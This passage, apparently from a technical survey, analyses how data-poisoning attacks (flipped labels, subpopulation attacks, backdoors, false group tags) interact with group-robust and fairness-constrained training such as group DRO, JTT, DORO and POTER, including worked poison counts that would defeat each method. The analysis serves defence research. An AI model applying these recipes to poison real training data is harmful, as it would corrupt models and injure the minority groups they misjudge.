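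The attacks in those experiments altered images and left the labels correct. SAGE would probably struggle with label flipping, because it compares images without using their labels, and a mislabelled photograph looks like any other photograph from its subgroup. To catch flipped labels, a filter has to compare each label with the labels of checked examples from the same subgroup.

Those checked examples must also be free of poison. *SAGE* cites work by Zeng and colleagues in which five defences that rely on a clean sample failed when less than 1% of the sample was poisoned. For one of them, a single poisoned image among 100 made it perform worse than random guessing. Professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisoned images with subtle alterations and correct labels.

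Flipped labels are easier to spot, at least when the correct label is obvious from the data, as with a photograph of a cat labeled "dog". But someone reading a census record can't tell whether the stated income is true, so checking that label means consulting an outside source for each person.

An inspector who searches for rare examples will also find the poison. In the subpopulation attack on Waterbirds, the training set held 56 genuine waterbirds on land and about 96 landbirds on land mislabelled as waterbirds. If a defender searched for trusted examples of the rare group by selecting images labelled "waterbird" with a land background, more than six in ten candidates would be poison.

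## Minimizing the worst group's loss when groups are labelled

A filter discards the points that a model fits worst, and many of those belong to rare groups. Group-robust training does the reverse and gives the worst-fitted group more influence. Its best-known form, group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), requires a group label for every training example as well as a class label. It replaces the average loss with the mean loss of whichever group has the highest:

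$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \ell_g(\theta), \qquad \ell_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\,:\,g_i=g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Group DRO measures each group's error against the training labels, which are what the attacker falsifies in a subpopulation attack. This weakens it as a defence, even though the attack raises one group's error and group DRO is designed to lower the highest group error.

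The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight q_g for each group. The weights start equal and always add up to 1. Each step raises every weight exponentially in the group's current loss, rescales the weights, and then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta_q \ell_h}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla \ell_g(\theta)$$

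The step sizes η_q and η_θ control how fast the weights and the parameters change. In practice, each step estimates the losses from a small batch, and an epoch takes less than 5% longer than in standard training.

Group DRO has little effect on a network that can fit every training point, because every group's training loss is then close to zero. On CelebA, with the usual training settings, group DRO and standard training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a much stronger penalty on large parameters, which stops the network from memorizing the training data. Worst-group accuracy then rose to 86.7% with group DRO and fell to 37.8% with standard training. These 2019 figures are for unpoisoned data, and Jo and colleagues' 2025 result for group DRO on Waterbirds is consistent with them. The penalty also matters for security, because a network that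 cannot memorize false labels keeps a high loss on the poisoned group, which leads group DRO to give that group more weight.

### What poison does to the weights

Suppose a group has 100 clean points, and an attacker adds 50 copies of them with the opposite label. As in the TRIM example, the model gives all 150 points the same probability p, here of having the correct label. The group's mean loss is

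$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{3}\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at p = 2/3, where it equals 0.64. No model can do better. If the clean groups have a loss of 0.10 and η_q is 0.01, the poisoned group's weight grows to over 200 times that of any clean group within 1,000 steps.

The model still predicts the correct label in the attacked group, but the other groups lose protection. The objective depends only on the highest group loss, so differences below 0.64 in the other groups don't affect it. A model that assigned only 53% probability to the correct label of every clean point outside the attacked group would do equally well on this objective.

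With 200 poison points instead of 50, the lowest possible loss is again 0.64, but it now occurs at p = 1/3. The poisoned group gets the same weight in both cases, even though the extra weight pushes the model toward the right label with 50 poison points and toward the wrong one with 200.

The weight makes a difference when groups share parameters. Imagine a logistic model with a score s in favour of the correct label for the attacked group and a score of s + 1 for a neighbouring group of 300 correctly labelled points. Under standard training the neighbours pull s upwards. Under group DRO they stop counting as soon as their loss is below the attacked group's. Solving for s gives these probabilities of the correct label:

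| Clean and poison points in the attacked group | Training | Attacked group | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | Standard | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 100 and 50 | Group DRO | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 100 and 200 | Standard | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 100 and 200 | Group DRO | 0.33 | 0.58 |

At a poison ratio of 2, standard training still classifies the attacked group correctly because of its neighbours. Group DRO misclassifies the whole group and only just classifies the neighbours correctly, which is close to what a subpopulation attacker wants.

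On the standard benchmarks, each group is a combination of class and attribute, so flipping a label also changes the group. The 96 or so landbirds on land that Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues mislabelled "waterbird" would therefore join the rarest group, the 56 genuine waterbirds on land. Under standard training, those 96 are set against around 3,500 correctly labelled landbirds on land, so a model that cannot tell the two sets apart should give such an image a 97% chance of being a landbird. Group DRO has to balance the average loss on the 3,500 against the average loss on a group in which 63% of labels are false. If the genuine waterbirds on land add no loss, the two averages are equal when the model gives a landbird on land a 58% chance of being a landbird. A poison ratio of 0.03, too small to do much harm under standard training, could therefore bring the model close to random guessing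 on these images.

Group distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is designed to be robust to changes in how common each group is. Sagawa and colleagues define the distributions the model must handle as all mixtures of the training groups. If one group contains poison, any mixture that includes that group contains it too. *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks* (2020) applies a different kind of DRO, which trains for the worst distribution within a given distance of the corrupted data. The clean distribution can fall within that distance, so this method can offer a guarantee on clean data, which group DRO does not.

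### Random noise in one group

In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) observed the shift of weight when they trained a linear classifier on three groups of 450, 450 and 100 points, all with the same correct decision boundary. They randomly flipped 20% of the labels in one of the large groups, which keeps that group's loss at 0.50 or above. Group DRO ended up training only on the noisy group and ignored the 550 clean points in the other two.

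Their alternative, Common Gradient Descent (CGD), favours the group whose gradient step would most reduce the loss summed over all groups. Its weights follow the rule

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i \exp\Big(\eta \sum_j \sqrt{\ell_i \ell_j}\,\cos(\nabla \ell_i, \nabla \ell_j)\Big)$$

with rescaling after each step. The cosine is 1 if training on group i also helps group j, 0 if it has no effect, and −1 if it does the opposite of what group j needs. In the noisy experiment CGD cut the worst group's test loss from 0.35 to 0.25. The learned parameters also varied much less between runs, with a variance of 0.32 against 1.88. In a similar test on handwritten digits with a deep network, worst-group accuracy was 88.8% with CGD and 85.9% with group DRO. Piratla and colleagues compared the two methods only with each other here, so the experiment doesn't reveal whether group DRO did worse than standard training.

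On the ordinary benchmarks, CGD reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 85.0% for group DRO, and 90.0% on CelebA, compared with 86.1%. The advantage on Waterbirds may reflect tuning, since Jo and colleagues later exceeded both Waterbirds figures with group DRO.

CGD should help against poison that conflicts with the data around it, as in the example with the neighbours. It should help much less if the attacked group is isolated, because CGD's rule reduces to that of group DRO when the gradients of different groups are orthogonal. An attacker who knows that the defender uses CGD would therefore look for a cluster that the model already separates from the rest, and could find one by clustering on the model's internal representation, as Jagielski and colleagues did for other reasons.

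These experiments used random flips within large groups, not flips chosen to do damage. Direct tests of group DRO against a subpopulation attack are hard to find, whether or not the attack is adapted to the defence. In the closest work, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues combined group-robust training with a poisoning filter. The case against group DRO as a defence therefore rests on the arithmetic and on group DRO's behaviour under noise.

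### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting, which takes less computation because it freezes every layer of an existing network except the last. It retrains that layer on a small sample with equally many examples from each group. They assume that the network has already learned the right features but gives too much weight to the misleading ones. The small sample also appeals to a defender because a person could check a few hundred labels by hand.

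If nobody checks them, balancing concentrates the poison. With the same 96 mislabelled landbirds, the rarest group has 152 members, so the balanced sample has 152 images from each of the four groups. That sample includes all 96 mislabelled landbirds but only 152 correctly labelled landbirds on land. Balancing discards clean images and so raises the poison ratio from 0.03 to 0.63.

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, measured how randomly flipped class labels affect last-layer retraining. The network had been trained on clean data, and the group labels were correct. Flipping 30% of the class labels in the retraining sample reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.3% to 78.1% when the sample was balanced, and from 91.6% to 84.8% when they kept all the data and gave rare groups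 more weight. Worst-group accuracy fell by less than 5 points on CelebA and did not clearly fall on online comments.

They also proposed a repair, which replaces each label with the majority label among the point's nearest neighbours in the network's representation. With it, a related method that infers the groups improved to 86.9% on Waterbirds at 30% noise. The repair works because random flips are scattered, so most neighbours of a mislabelled point have correct labels. Stromberg and colleagues note an exception for small clusters that are especially noisy, and a subpopulation attack creates such a cluster. Where poison outnumbers clean points, the vote would overwrite the remaining correct labels, much as Deep k-NN would flag the clean points.

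The poisoning attacks by Jagielski and colleagues did considerable damage to the small face model, in which training adjusted only the last layer or layers. The training data were not balanced, but the result suggests that freezing the features isn't enough if the last layer learns from poisoned labels.

A defender could retrain only on checked examples, but rare groups may have very few of them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested both methods under this scarcity. In four of their five image data sets, each rare group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. The fifth, photographs of ovarian follicles, had 93 training images in its smallest group. The study uses "poisoned" to describe data with a built-in misleading correlation, such as a watermark that is bolder on smiling faces. The table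 gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, and its last column uses group labels predicted by an automatic tool.

| Data set | No correction | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | Group DRO, guessed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 49.0 |
| Squares, one rare group | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 56.0 |
| Smiling, two rare groups | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 40.8 |
| Smiling, one rare group | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | – |
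| Blond hair, two rare groups | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | – |
| Blond hair, one rare group | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | – |
| Tumour slides, two rare groups | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | – |
| Tumour slides, one rare group | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 38.6 |
| Ovarian follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 59.3 |

Both methods usually helped, but by very uneven amounts. Neither did much for blond hair, where eight faces are hardly enough to represent a group. The experiment's design put both methods at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on images that the network had already seen and mostly classified perfectly, which left almost no error to learn from. They also applied group DRO to finished models instead of training with it from the start.

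When a rare group has two validation images, accuracy on that group can only be 0, 50 or 100%, which makes it hard to choose between models. An attacker who mislabelled one of the two images could change which model the defender picks.

### False group labels

Group DRO relies on the group labels being correct as much as it relies on the class labels. An attacker who can set the group labels has at least two further options, both of which follow directly from the formula.

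One attack is to reduce the weight the algorithm gives a group. Suppose the 56 waterbirds on land have a mean loss of 1.0. The attacker adds 504 easy, correctly classified images from elsewhere and tags them as waterbirds on land. The group's mean loss drops to about 0.1, so the algorithm shifts weight to other groups while the original 56 images stay misclassified. Every class label is correct, so a filter that looks for wrong class labels would find nothing.

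An attacker can also capture the weight that training gives to the worst group. The attacker adds copies of 28 of the smallest group's 56 images, with the class labels flipped and the group tags unchanged. The copies make up less than 0.6% of the training set, but they keep the group's loss at 0.64 or above if the model cannot tell them from the originals. Targeting the smallest group requires the fewest copies, whichever group the attacker wants to harm.

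Accidental errors in the group labels seem less dangerous, though the evidence is mixed. Supplementary experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggested that group DRO can keep worst-group accuracy high even when the groups are imperfectly specified. In Delzer and Bender's tests, guessed labels made little difference on the squares, where nearly all of them were correct. On the tumour slides with one rare group, guessed labels lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 38.6%, below that of the uncorrected model. On smiling faces, it rose from 4.8% to 40.8%, although only 20% of the images that the tool had placed in one of the rare groups belonged there. Delzer and Bender attribute these swings mainly to the tiny validation sets.

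Other methods aim to cope with unreliable or missing group labels. Piratla and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues that handles noisy ones by weighting individual examples as well as groups. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, deal with labels that are missing. Their method, worst-off DRO, assigns the unlabelled points to groups in whatever way makes the worst group's loss highest, and trains against that assignment. Two constraints limit the choice: known group labels stay as they are, and each group's share of the data must stay within a tolerance ε of its true share. With N training points, the permitted assignments include the true one with probability at least

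$$1 - 2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$$

For 10,000 points and a tolerance of two percentage points, that probability is over 99.9%. Whenever it holds, the loss the method minimizes is an upper bound on the group DRO loss with the true groups.

The guarantee assumes that the known group labels are correct, so a poisoner can break it by giving points false group labels. It also requires either the true group shares or group labels that are missing completely at random, so that the labelled points give a fair estimate of the shares. A poisoner who chooses which points have group labels breaks this second assumption.

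The defender could keep only the group labels of a trusted sample and treat the rest as missing. That would stop lies about group membership, but it could make false class labels more harmful. Lokhande and colleagues explain that their method for missing group labels tends to assign high-loss points to groups that are rare and already have a high weight. Points with flipped class labels often have high losses, so the method would move them into the rare groups and give them more weight in training.

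## Group-robust training when groups are not labelled

Group labels are expensive to collect, and privacy concerns may keep a developer from recording attributes such as race. Several training methods therefore estimate which points belong to neglected groups. Most start with the points a first model gets wrong, because a model that has learned only the common patterns makes mistakes on rare groups. It also gets mislabelled points wrong, so these methods can give extra weight to an attacker's data.

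### Learning from a first model's mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed the simplest of these methods, JTT for short. The developer trains a first model in the standard way but stops early and penalizes large parameters, so that the model can't memorize rare cases. The training points it misclassifies form an error set E. A second model then trains on all the data, with each point in E counted λ times:

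$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\Big(\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i\notin E}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)\Big)$$

In the 2021 tests, which used no poisoned data, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Group DRO, which unlike JTT needs group labels, reached 91.4% and 88.9%.

The error set E is a rough guess even on clean data. On Waterbirds, it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these birds made up only 19.1% of the set. Which members of a group it contains hardly matters, since worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points when Liu and colleagues replaced every point in E with a random member of the same group. JTT seems to work by raising the total weight of the neglected groups.

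*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, which clusters the first model's internal representations within each class and then runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. An attacker who chooses a target by clustering, as Jagielski and colleagues did, follows nearly the same procedure. GEORGE may therefore make the attacked cluster a separate group, with a high loss and a growing weight.

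JTT also needs some group labels so that the developer can choose λ and the stopping point. When Liu and colleagues chose them by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, JTT's worst-group accuracy dropped to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both below standard training. A small labelled validation set is enough, though. With 119 labelled Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was still 86.9%.

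### What upweighting does to poison

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran both methods on poisoned data. Their subpopulation attack on Waterbirds, described earlier, mislabelled about 96 landbirds on land as waterbirds (2% of the training set). They also tried a backdoor triggered by a white square in the corner of the image, and a targeted attack that subtly alters correctly labelled images. Each of these two attacks used poison equal to 1% of the training set.

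To isolate the effect of upweighting, they compared the ordinary method with a version in which they removed all poison from the upweighted set by hand but left it in the training data at its normal weight. Each pair in the table gives the percentage for that version first and for the ordinary method second.

| Method and data | Attack | Poison upweighted | Rarest group upweighted | Attack success | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
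|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds | Subpopulation | 98.2 | 94.6 | 0.8 → 31.4 | 82.3 → 61.6 | 90.8 → 66.0 |
| JTT, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 98.5 | 94.6 | 0.5 → 20.4 | 81.4 → 78.0 | 91.0 → 86.7 |
| JTT, Waterbirds | Targeted | 100.0 | 96.2 | 13.3 → 20.0 | 75.9 → 76.1 | 91.3 → 89.9 |
| JTT, CelebA | Backdoor | 99.9 | 96.7 | 0.3 → 97.7 | 79.2 → 79.3 | 83.6 → 82.6 |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 98.5 | 93.4 | 0.4 → 15.8 | 79.3 → 77.3 | 93.1 → 79.4 |

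Attack success is defined differently for each attack. For the subpopulation attack, it is the relative fall in the target group's accuracy compared with a model trained without poison. For the backdoor, it is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly without the trigger but wrongly with it. For the targeted attack, it is the share of five chosen images that the model misclassifies. With three runs of five images each, the rise from 13.3% to 20.0% is one image out of 15, so that row is not evidence of amplification.

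The other rows are much clearer. Both methods upweighted nearly all the poison, a slightly higher share than they upweighted of the rarest group. They upweighted between 5% and 12.5% of the common groups. The subpopulation attack did a lot of damage but would be easy to notice, because it targeted the largest group and lowered overall accuracy by 25 points. The backdoor on CelebA is more worrying because it worked on almost every image without changing worst-group accuracy, and overall accuracy fell by only one point.

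These attackers knew which groups a model learns most easily and took their poison from those groups, but they didn't otherwise adapt to JTT or GEORGE. In another CelebA test, a backdoor attack worked without this knowledge. The attacker took poison from a whole class, regardless of group, and succeeded 90.7% of the time with one class and 97.3% with the other.

A simplified example shows why so little poison is enough. Suppose a cluster has 100 clean points, the attacker adds 10 copies with the wrong label, and the model must give all 110 the same label. The first model learns the correct label and misclassifies the 10 copies. With λ = 100, the second model trains on the equivalent of 1,000 false labels and 100 true ones, and learns the false label. If the attacker adds 150 copies instead, the first model learns the false label and the 100 clean points enter the error set. The second model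 then trains on the equivalent of 10,000 true labels and 150 false ones, and learns the correct label.

In this setting JTT reverses whatever the first model learned about the cluster. Standard training fails only when the poison ratio exceeds 1, but JTT fails at any ratio between 0.01 and 1. An attacker who knows that the defender uses JTT should therefore add less poison. Real models share parameters between clusters, so the thresholds won't be this sharp. There seems to be no published test of JTT at ratios above 1, where it might help.

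The same arithmetic applies to the Waterbirds attack. According to Liu and colleagues' figures, the first model misclassified only about 4 of the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land without poison. If it misclassifies equally few with poison present, JTT raises the effective poison ratio in this group from 0.03 to about 2.4.

Reducing λ from 100 to 20 raised the Waterbirds backdoor's success rate from 20.4% to 66.6%. A larger network also raised the rate, to 70.6%, in line with Gupta and colleagues' results on model size. Some of these figures vary by 10 points or more between runs.

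The comparison with standard training depends on the amount of poison. The table below shows Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues' results, in per cent, for a subpopulation attack on the full CelebA data.

| Poison, share of training set | Attack success, standard | Attack success, JTT | Worst-group accuracy, standard | Worst-group accuracy, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 43.3 | 82.2 |
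| 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 41.1 | 83.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 14.1 | 45.0 | 77.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 46.8 | 45.6 | 48.2 |

With 0.5% poison, or about 800 images, JTT doubled the accuracy of the worst group, but the attacked group lost 6.3% of its accuracy. A developer who expects no more poison than that could reasonably accept the tradeoff. At 2% poison, nearly all the benefit to the worst group was gone, and the attacked group lost almost half of its accuracy.

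Other methods that give more weight to poorly fitted points probably share the weakness. AFR does this when it retrains a network's last layer. On a data set of sentence pairs with 1% poison, the attacked group lost 14.4% of its accuracy with AFR and 5.3% with standard training. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues argue that the same should happen with methods that give more weight to points on which several models disagree, but they didn't test those.

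### What the theorem rules out

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved a result about loss as a signal, for a setting with two classes, one binary attribute, and poison made of genuine inputs with flipped labels. Let p_g be the average probability that the first model gives to the correct label in clean group g. When the attacker flips the labels of points from g, the model gives the false label an average probability of 1 − p_g.

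Let m be the group that the model fits best. The proof assumes that poison is scarce enough for the model to fit group m better than it fits poison made from any group, so p_m > 1 − p_g for every g. Rearranging gives

$$1 - p_m < p_g \quad \text{for every group } g$$

Poison made from the best-fitted group therefore fits worse, on average, than any clean group, including the minority. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 in the best-fitted group and 0.30 in the minority, it gives the poison's labels a probability of 0.05.

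The theorem extends this from averages to individual points. It assumes that the probabilities for poison and for clean points of a given group are independent, with means μ_p and μ_c and the same standard deviation σ. If

$$\sigma \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\delta}} - 1}\;\cdot\;\frac{\mu_c - \mu_p}{2}$$

then a random clean point has a lower loss than a random poison point with probability above 1 − δ. A method that upweights every point above some loss will then pick up the poison before it picks up the minority.

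The scarcity assumption is reasonable when the attacker controls few points, but it can fail in a cluster where poison outnumbers clean data, because the model then fits the false labels better than the true ones. The source group also matters. On CelebA, backdoor poison made from the three common groups succeeded at least 91% of the time, while poison made from blond men succeeded 0.1% of the time. A likely reason is that the first model already misclassifies most blond men as non-blond, so the flipped labels match its predictions and JTT does not upweight those points.

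The limit on σ is much harder to satisfy. For a probability of 90%, σ can be at most 0.116 times the difference between the means, which is about 0.03 in the example with means of 0.30 and 0.05. A model's confidence surely varies by more than three percentage points between photographs, so the theorem will rarely apply to real images as it stands.

The theorem also proves less than Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues claim. Under its own assumptions, a threshold on loss can separate poison from minority data, though they conclude that none can. The proof shows that poison probably falls below the midpoint between μ_p and μ_c and that clean points probably fall above it, so a defender who discarded everything below the midpoint would remove most of the poison and keep most of the minority. The theorem does rule out a method like JTT, which has a lower threshold for upweighting but no upper one.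 Whether an upper threshold works in practice depends on how much the losses of poison and minority points overlap.

### Filtering before upweighting

In the comparison above, keeping poison out of the upweighted set made most of the attacks fail. A filter might keep it out without being told which points are poison. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds with the backdoor attack, using EPIc, which looks for points with isolated gradients. They removed every point it flagged from JTT's error set. EPIc flags more points the longer it runs, so they stopped it at three different times.

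Stopping early left enough poison in the error set for the attack to keep working. Stopping late cut the attack's success below 1%, but by then EPIc had flagged so many waterbirds on land that JTT could no longer help them, and worst-group accuracy fell by over 35 points. A perfect filter would have kept worst-group accuracy above 80% and attack success below 1%, so combining a filter with JTT can work. But EPIc flags poison and the rarest group at about the same rate, so no stopping time gives a good result on both measures. Overall accuracy stayed above 80% in every version, so a developer would not have noticed the problem from it. The attack wasn't adapted to either method.

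### Training on the worst-fitted fraction

Another family of methods skips the first model. At every step it trains on whichever points currently have the highest losses. For a chosen fraction β of n training points, the objective is

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{|S| = \beta n}\ \frac{1}{\beta n}\sum_{i \in S}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

This quantity is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). If β is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, CVaR is an upper bound on every group's average loss, because no group can have a higher average loss than the worst-fitted fraction β of the points. The defender needs to know only how small the smallest group might be.

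Under the bound, any set of βn points counts as a possible group, even one made up entirely of poisoned points. If β were set to 1.2%, the proportion of images that show waterbirds on land, S would hold fewer than 60 images. The 96 mislabelled landbirds could fill S, and no other images would then affect training until the loss on those landbirds fell.

The method has done poorly even without an attacker. In the 2021 tests by Liu and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 75.9%, about 3 points above standard training. The set S changed constantly, and waterbirds on land made up 1% to 10% of it.

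Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, traced the problem to outliers. On COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, worst-fraction training gave unstable models that did worse than standard training. When they removed the 1,000 worst-fitted of the 5,049 training records, the instability disappeared. They then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random. Standard training was barely affected, but worst-fraction training became inaccurate and unstable again.

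DORO adds an upper loss threshold, which JTT lacks. In each batch it sorts the points by loss, ignores a small fraction ε with the highest losses, and applies the worst-fraction objective to the rest. On CelebA, ignoring those points raised the accuracy of the worst of 16 overlapping groups from 66.4% to 72.2%, compared with 53.9% for standard training. On online comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.9% to 68.0%. Nobody had poisoned these data sets, so the gains come from ignoring ordinary errors and unusual points.

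The choice of ε, the fraction of the data DORO ignores, shows how outliers and minorities overlap. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was highest when DORO ignored 0.5% of the data, and it fell when DORO ignored much more. The smallest group, blond men, makes up about 0.8%. Suppose an attacker adds poison equal to 1% of the training set, as in the backdoor tests. To ignore all of it, the defender has to ignore over 1,600 images per pass, which is more than the 1,387 blond men in the data. Because DORO ignores the images with the highest loss, it drops any blond men with a higher loss than the poison before it drops the poison.

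DORO comes with a guarantee, but the guarantee is weak for small groups. Let π be the smallest group's share of the clean data and σ an upper limit on the root-mean-square loss over that data. If ε is at least the true share of outliers, Zhai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{worst-group loss} \le \max\left\{3\,L_{\text{DORO}},\ \frac{3\sigma}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\right\}$$

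where L_DORO is the loss that DORO minimizes. For π = 0.8% and ε = 0.5%, the second term is about 27σ. But no model of any kind can have a worst-group loss above σ/√π, which here is 11σ, because a higher loss in the group would push the root-mean-square loss over its limit. The guarantee improves on that only if ε/(1 − ε) is less than π/9. When all the poison is aimed at the smallest group, this means a poison ratio below 1/9, far less than in Jagielski and colleagues' attacks.

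An attacker who knows about DORO can also add more poisoned points to a cluster than it has clean ones. As in the TRIM example, the clean points then have the highest losses, so DORO ignores them. Zhai (2025), later reviewing this work in *Contextures*, is pessimistic about the whole approach and writes that heuristics such as reweighting usually don't work as expected when the data distribution shifts.

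### Erratic errors and consistent groups

Defenders of these methods reasonably reply that the members of a neglected group have something in common, whereas random label errors do not. A method that upweights only points with something in common should therefore find the group without upweighting the errors.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) builds this idea into the training. It trains a classifier against a second model, which weights the data points to make the classifier's loss as high as possible. The weighting model has to be very simple, such as a single linear layer that receives the classifier's features and the point's label, so it can learn to upweight images with the label "waterbird" and a land background but can't memorize a scattered list of mislabelled images.

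On clean data, this method matched JTT, with a worst-group accuracy of 86.4% on Waterbirds compared with 86.6% for JTT. With random label errors added to Waterbirds and CelebA, it did significantly better than both JTT and worst-fraction training. The reply therefore holds for random noise on these two data sets.

Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, make a similar argument about training over time. Their method, CreDRO, trains several models, most of which learn only from the highest-loss part of each batch. They flipped 10% or 20% of CIFAR-10's training labels at random and found that choosing points by loss still worked better than choosing them at random. They argue that a wrong label produces an erratic loss while a minority example produces a steadily high one, so mislabelled points rarely dominate the selection for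 long. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly. It measured how well the models recognized images from unfamiliar data sets, not worst-group accuracy, and used no poisoned data.

The mislabelled inputs in a subpopulation attack resemble one another, so the errors are not random. In the Waterbirds attack, the rule "label waterbird, land background" selects both the 56 genuine waterbirds on land and the 96 mislabelled landbirds. To tell them apart, the weighting model would have to recognize the bird, which the classifier has not yet learned to do. Losses on both kinds of image should also be steady, because each is outnumbered by similar-looking images with the other label.

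The theoretical part of *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* acknowledges that if the weighting model can cleanly separate the mislabelled points despite its simplicity, the classifier will presumably end up memorizing them. An attacker who targets a cluster is looking for points that can be separated this way. No published experiment seems to have tried this attack against either Bitrate-Constrained DRO or CreDRO.

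The closest experiment is by Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. They flipped labels at random, but only within the minority groups, and tested several methods, including Stromberg and colleagues' label repair by neighbour vote. That method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5% when the share of false labels in the minority groups rose from 10% to 60%. At 60%, only 34 labels are flipped among the waterbirds on land. The same method still scored 68.9% when 30% of labels, more than 1,400, were flipped evenly across the whole training set.

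Jo and colleagues' own method, POTER, held up much better, with 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA at 60% false labels. It ignores loss altogether. The defender supplies a validation set with correct class and group labels, and POTER builds a reference sample from its minority examples. It then computes the cheapest way to turn the training data into the reference sample, where moving a point costs more the further it has to go in the feature space of a pretrained network. Each training point gets a score f that measures how much the total cost would rise if that point counted for more, and a weight proportional to

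$$e^{-f/\tau}$$

where τ controls how strongly the weights differ. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird is far from the genuine waterbirds on land in the reference sample, so its score is high and its weight low.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports a similar result for a method that chooses weights by their estimated effect on a trusted, group-labelled sample. When up to 40% of the labels outside that sample were flipped at random, the method gave mislabelled minority points weights close to zero, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly.

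Both methods depend on a trusted sample that covers the rare groups, and Jo and colleagues leave open what happens when the sample misses one. Neither method has been tested against an adaptive poisoner. Against POTER, such an attacker could use the same kind of pretrained network to find the landbirds on land whose features are closest to those of waterbirds on land, and mislabel only those landbirds.

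## Fairness constraints, and limits that hold for every learner

Group-robust training changes how much each group counts during training. Fairness-constrained training requires the finished model to have nearly equal rates across groups on some measure, such as the share of people it accepts. This should hinder an attacker, because a model that fails one group will often violate the requirement, but the developer checks the requirement on training data that the attacker partly supplies.

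Demographic parity requires the groups to have equal rates of positive decisions. Equal opportunity compares only people whose correct label is positive, so creditworthy applicants from each group must have the same chance of a loan. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people whose correct label is negative. Under demographic parity, training becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big|\Pr[f_\theta = 1 \mid A=0] - \Pr[f_\theta = 1 \mid A=1]\big| \le \delta$$

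where f is the model's decision, A is the group, δ is the tolerance, and the probabilities are shares of the training data. Some methods train an ordinary model first and then adjust its decisions to meet the condition.

### Leverage over a small group

Suppose a lender has records of 9,000 majority applicants and 200 minority applicants, and half of each group is creditworthy. The attacker adds three copies of uncreditworthy minority applicants' records but labels them creditworthy. Assume, as in the earlier examples, that the model must treat all uncreditworthy minority applicants alike. The poison doesn't change the outcome of standard training, because the 100 true labels outnumber the three false ones.

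Under an exact equal-opportunity constraint, however, three poison points cause the model to misclassify half the minority. With those points in the training data, a model that gets every real applicant right appears to accept only 100 of 103 creditworthy minority applicants, or 97.1%, compared with 100% of the majority's. The model could restore equality by rejecting 2.9% of the 4,500 creditworthy majority applicants, which would make 134 training errors, including the three poison points. It could also restore equality by accepting every uncreditworthy minority applicant. Training favors this second option because it makes only 100 errors. A tolerance of 10 percentage points would keep the constraint satisfied for up to 11 poison points, but it would also permit a real gap of that size.

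Under demographic parity, the attacker doesn't need false class labels. Adding 200 records of people who should clearly be refused, with correct class labels but falsely tagged as minority members, would cut the minority's measured acceptance rate from 50% to 25%. To equalise acceptance rates, the model would then have to accept minority applicants it should refuse, or refuse creditworthy people in the majority.

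### What attacks on constrained models did

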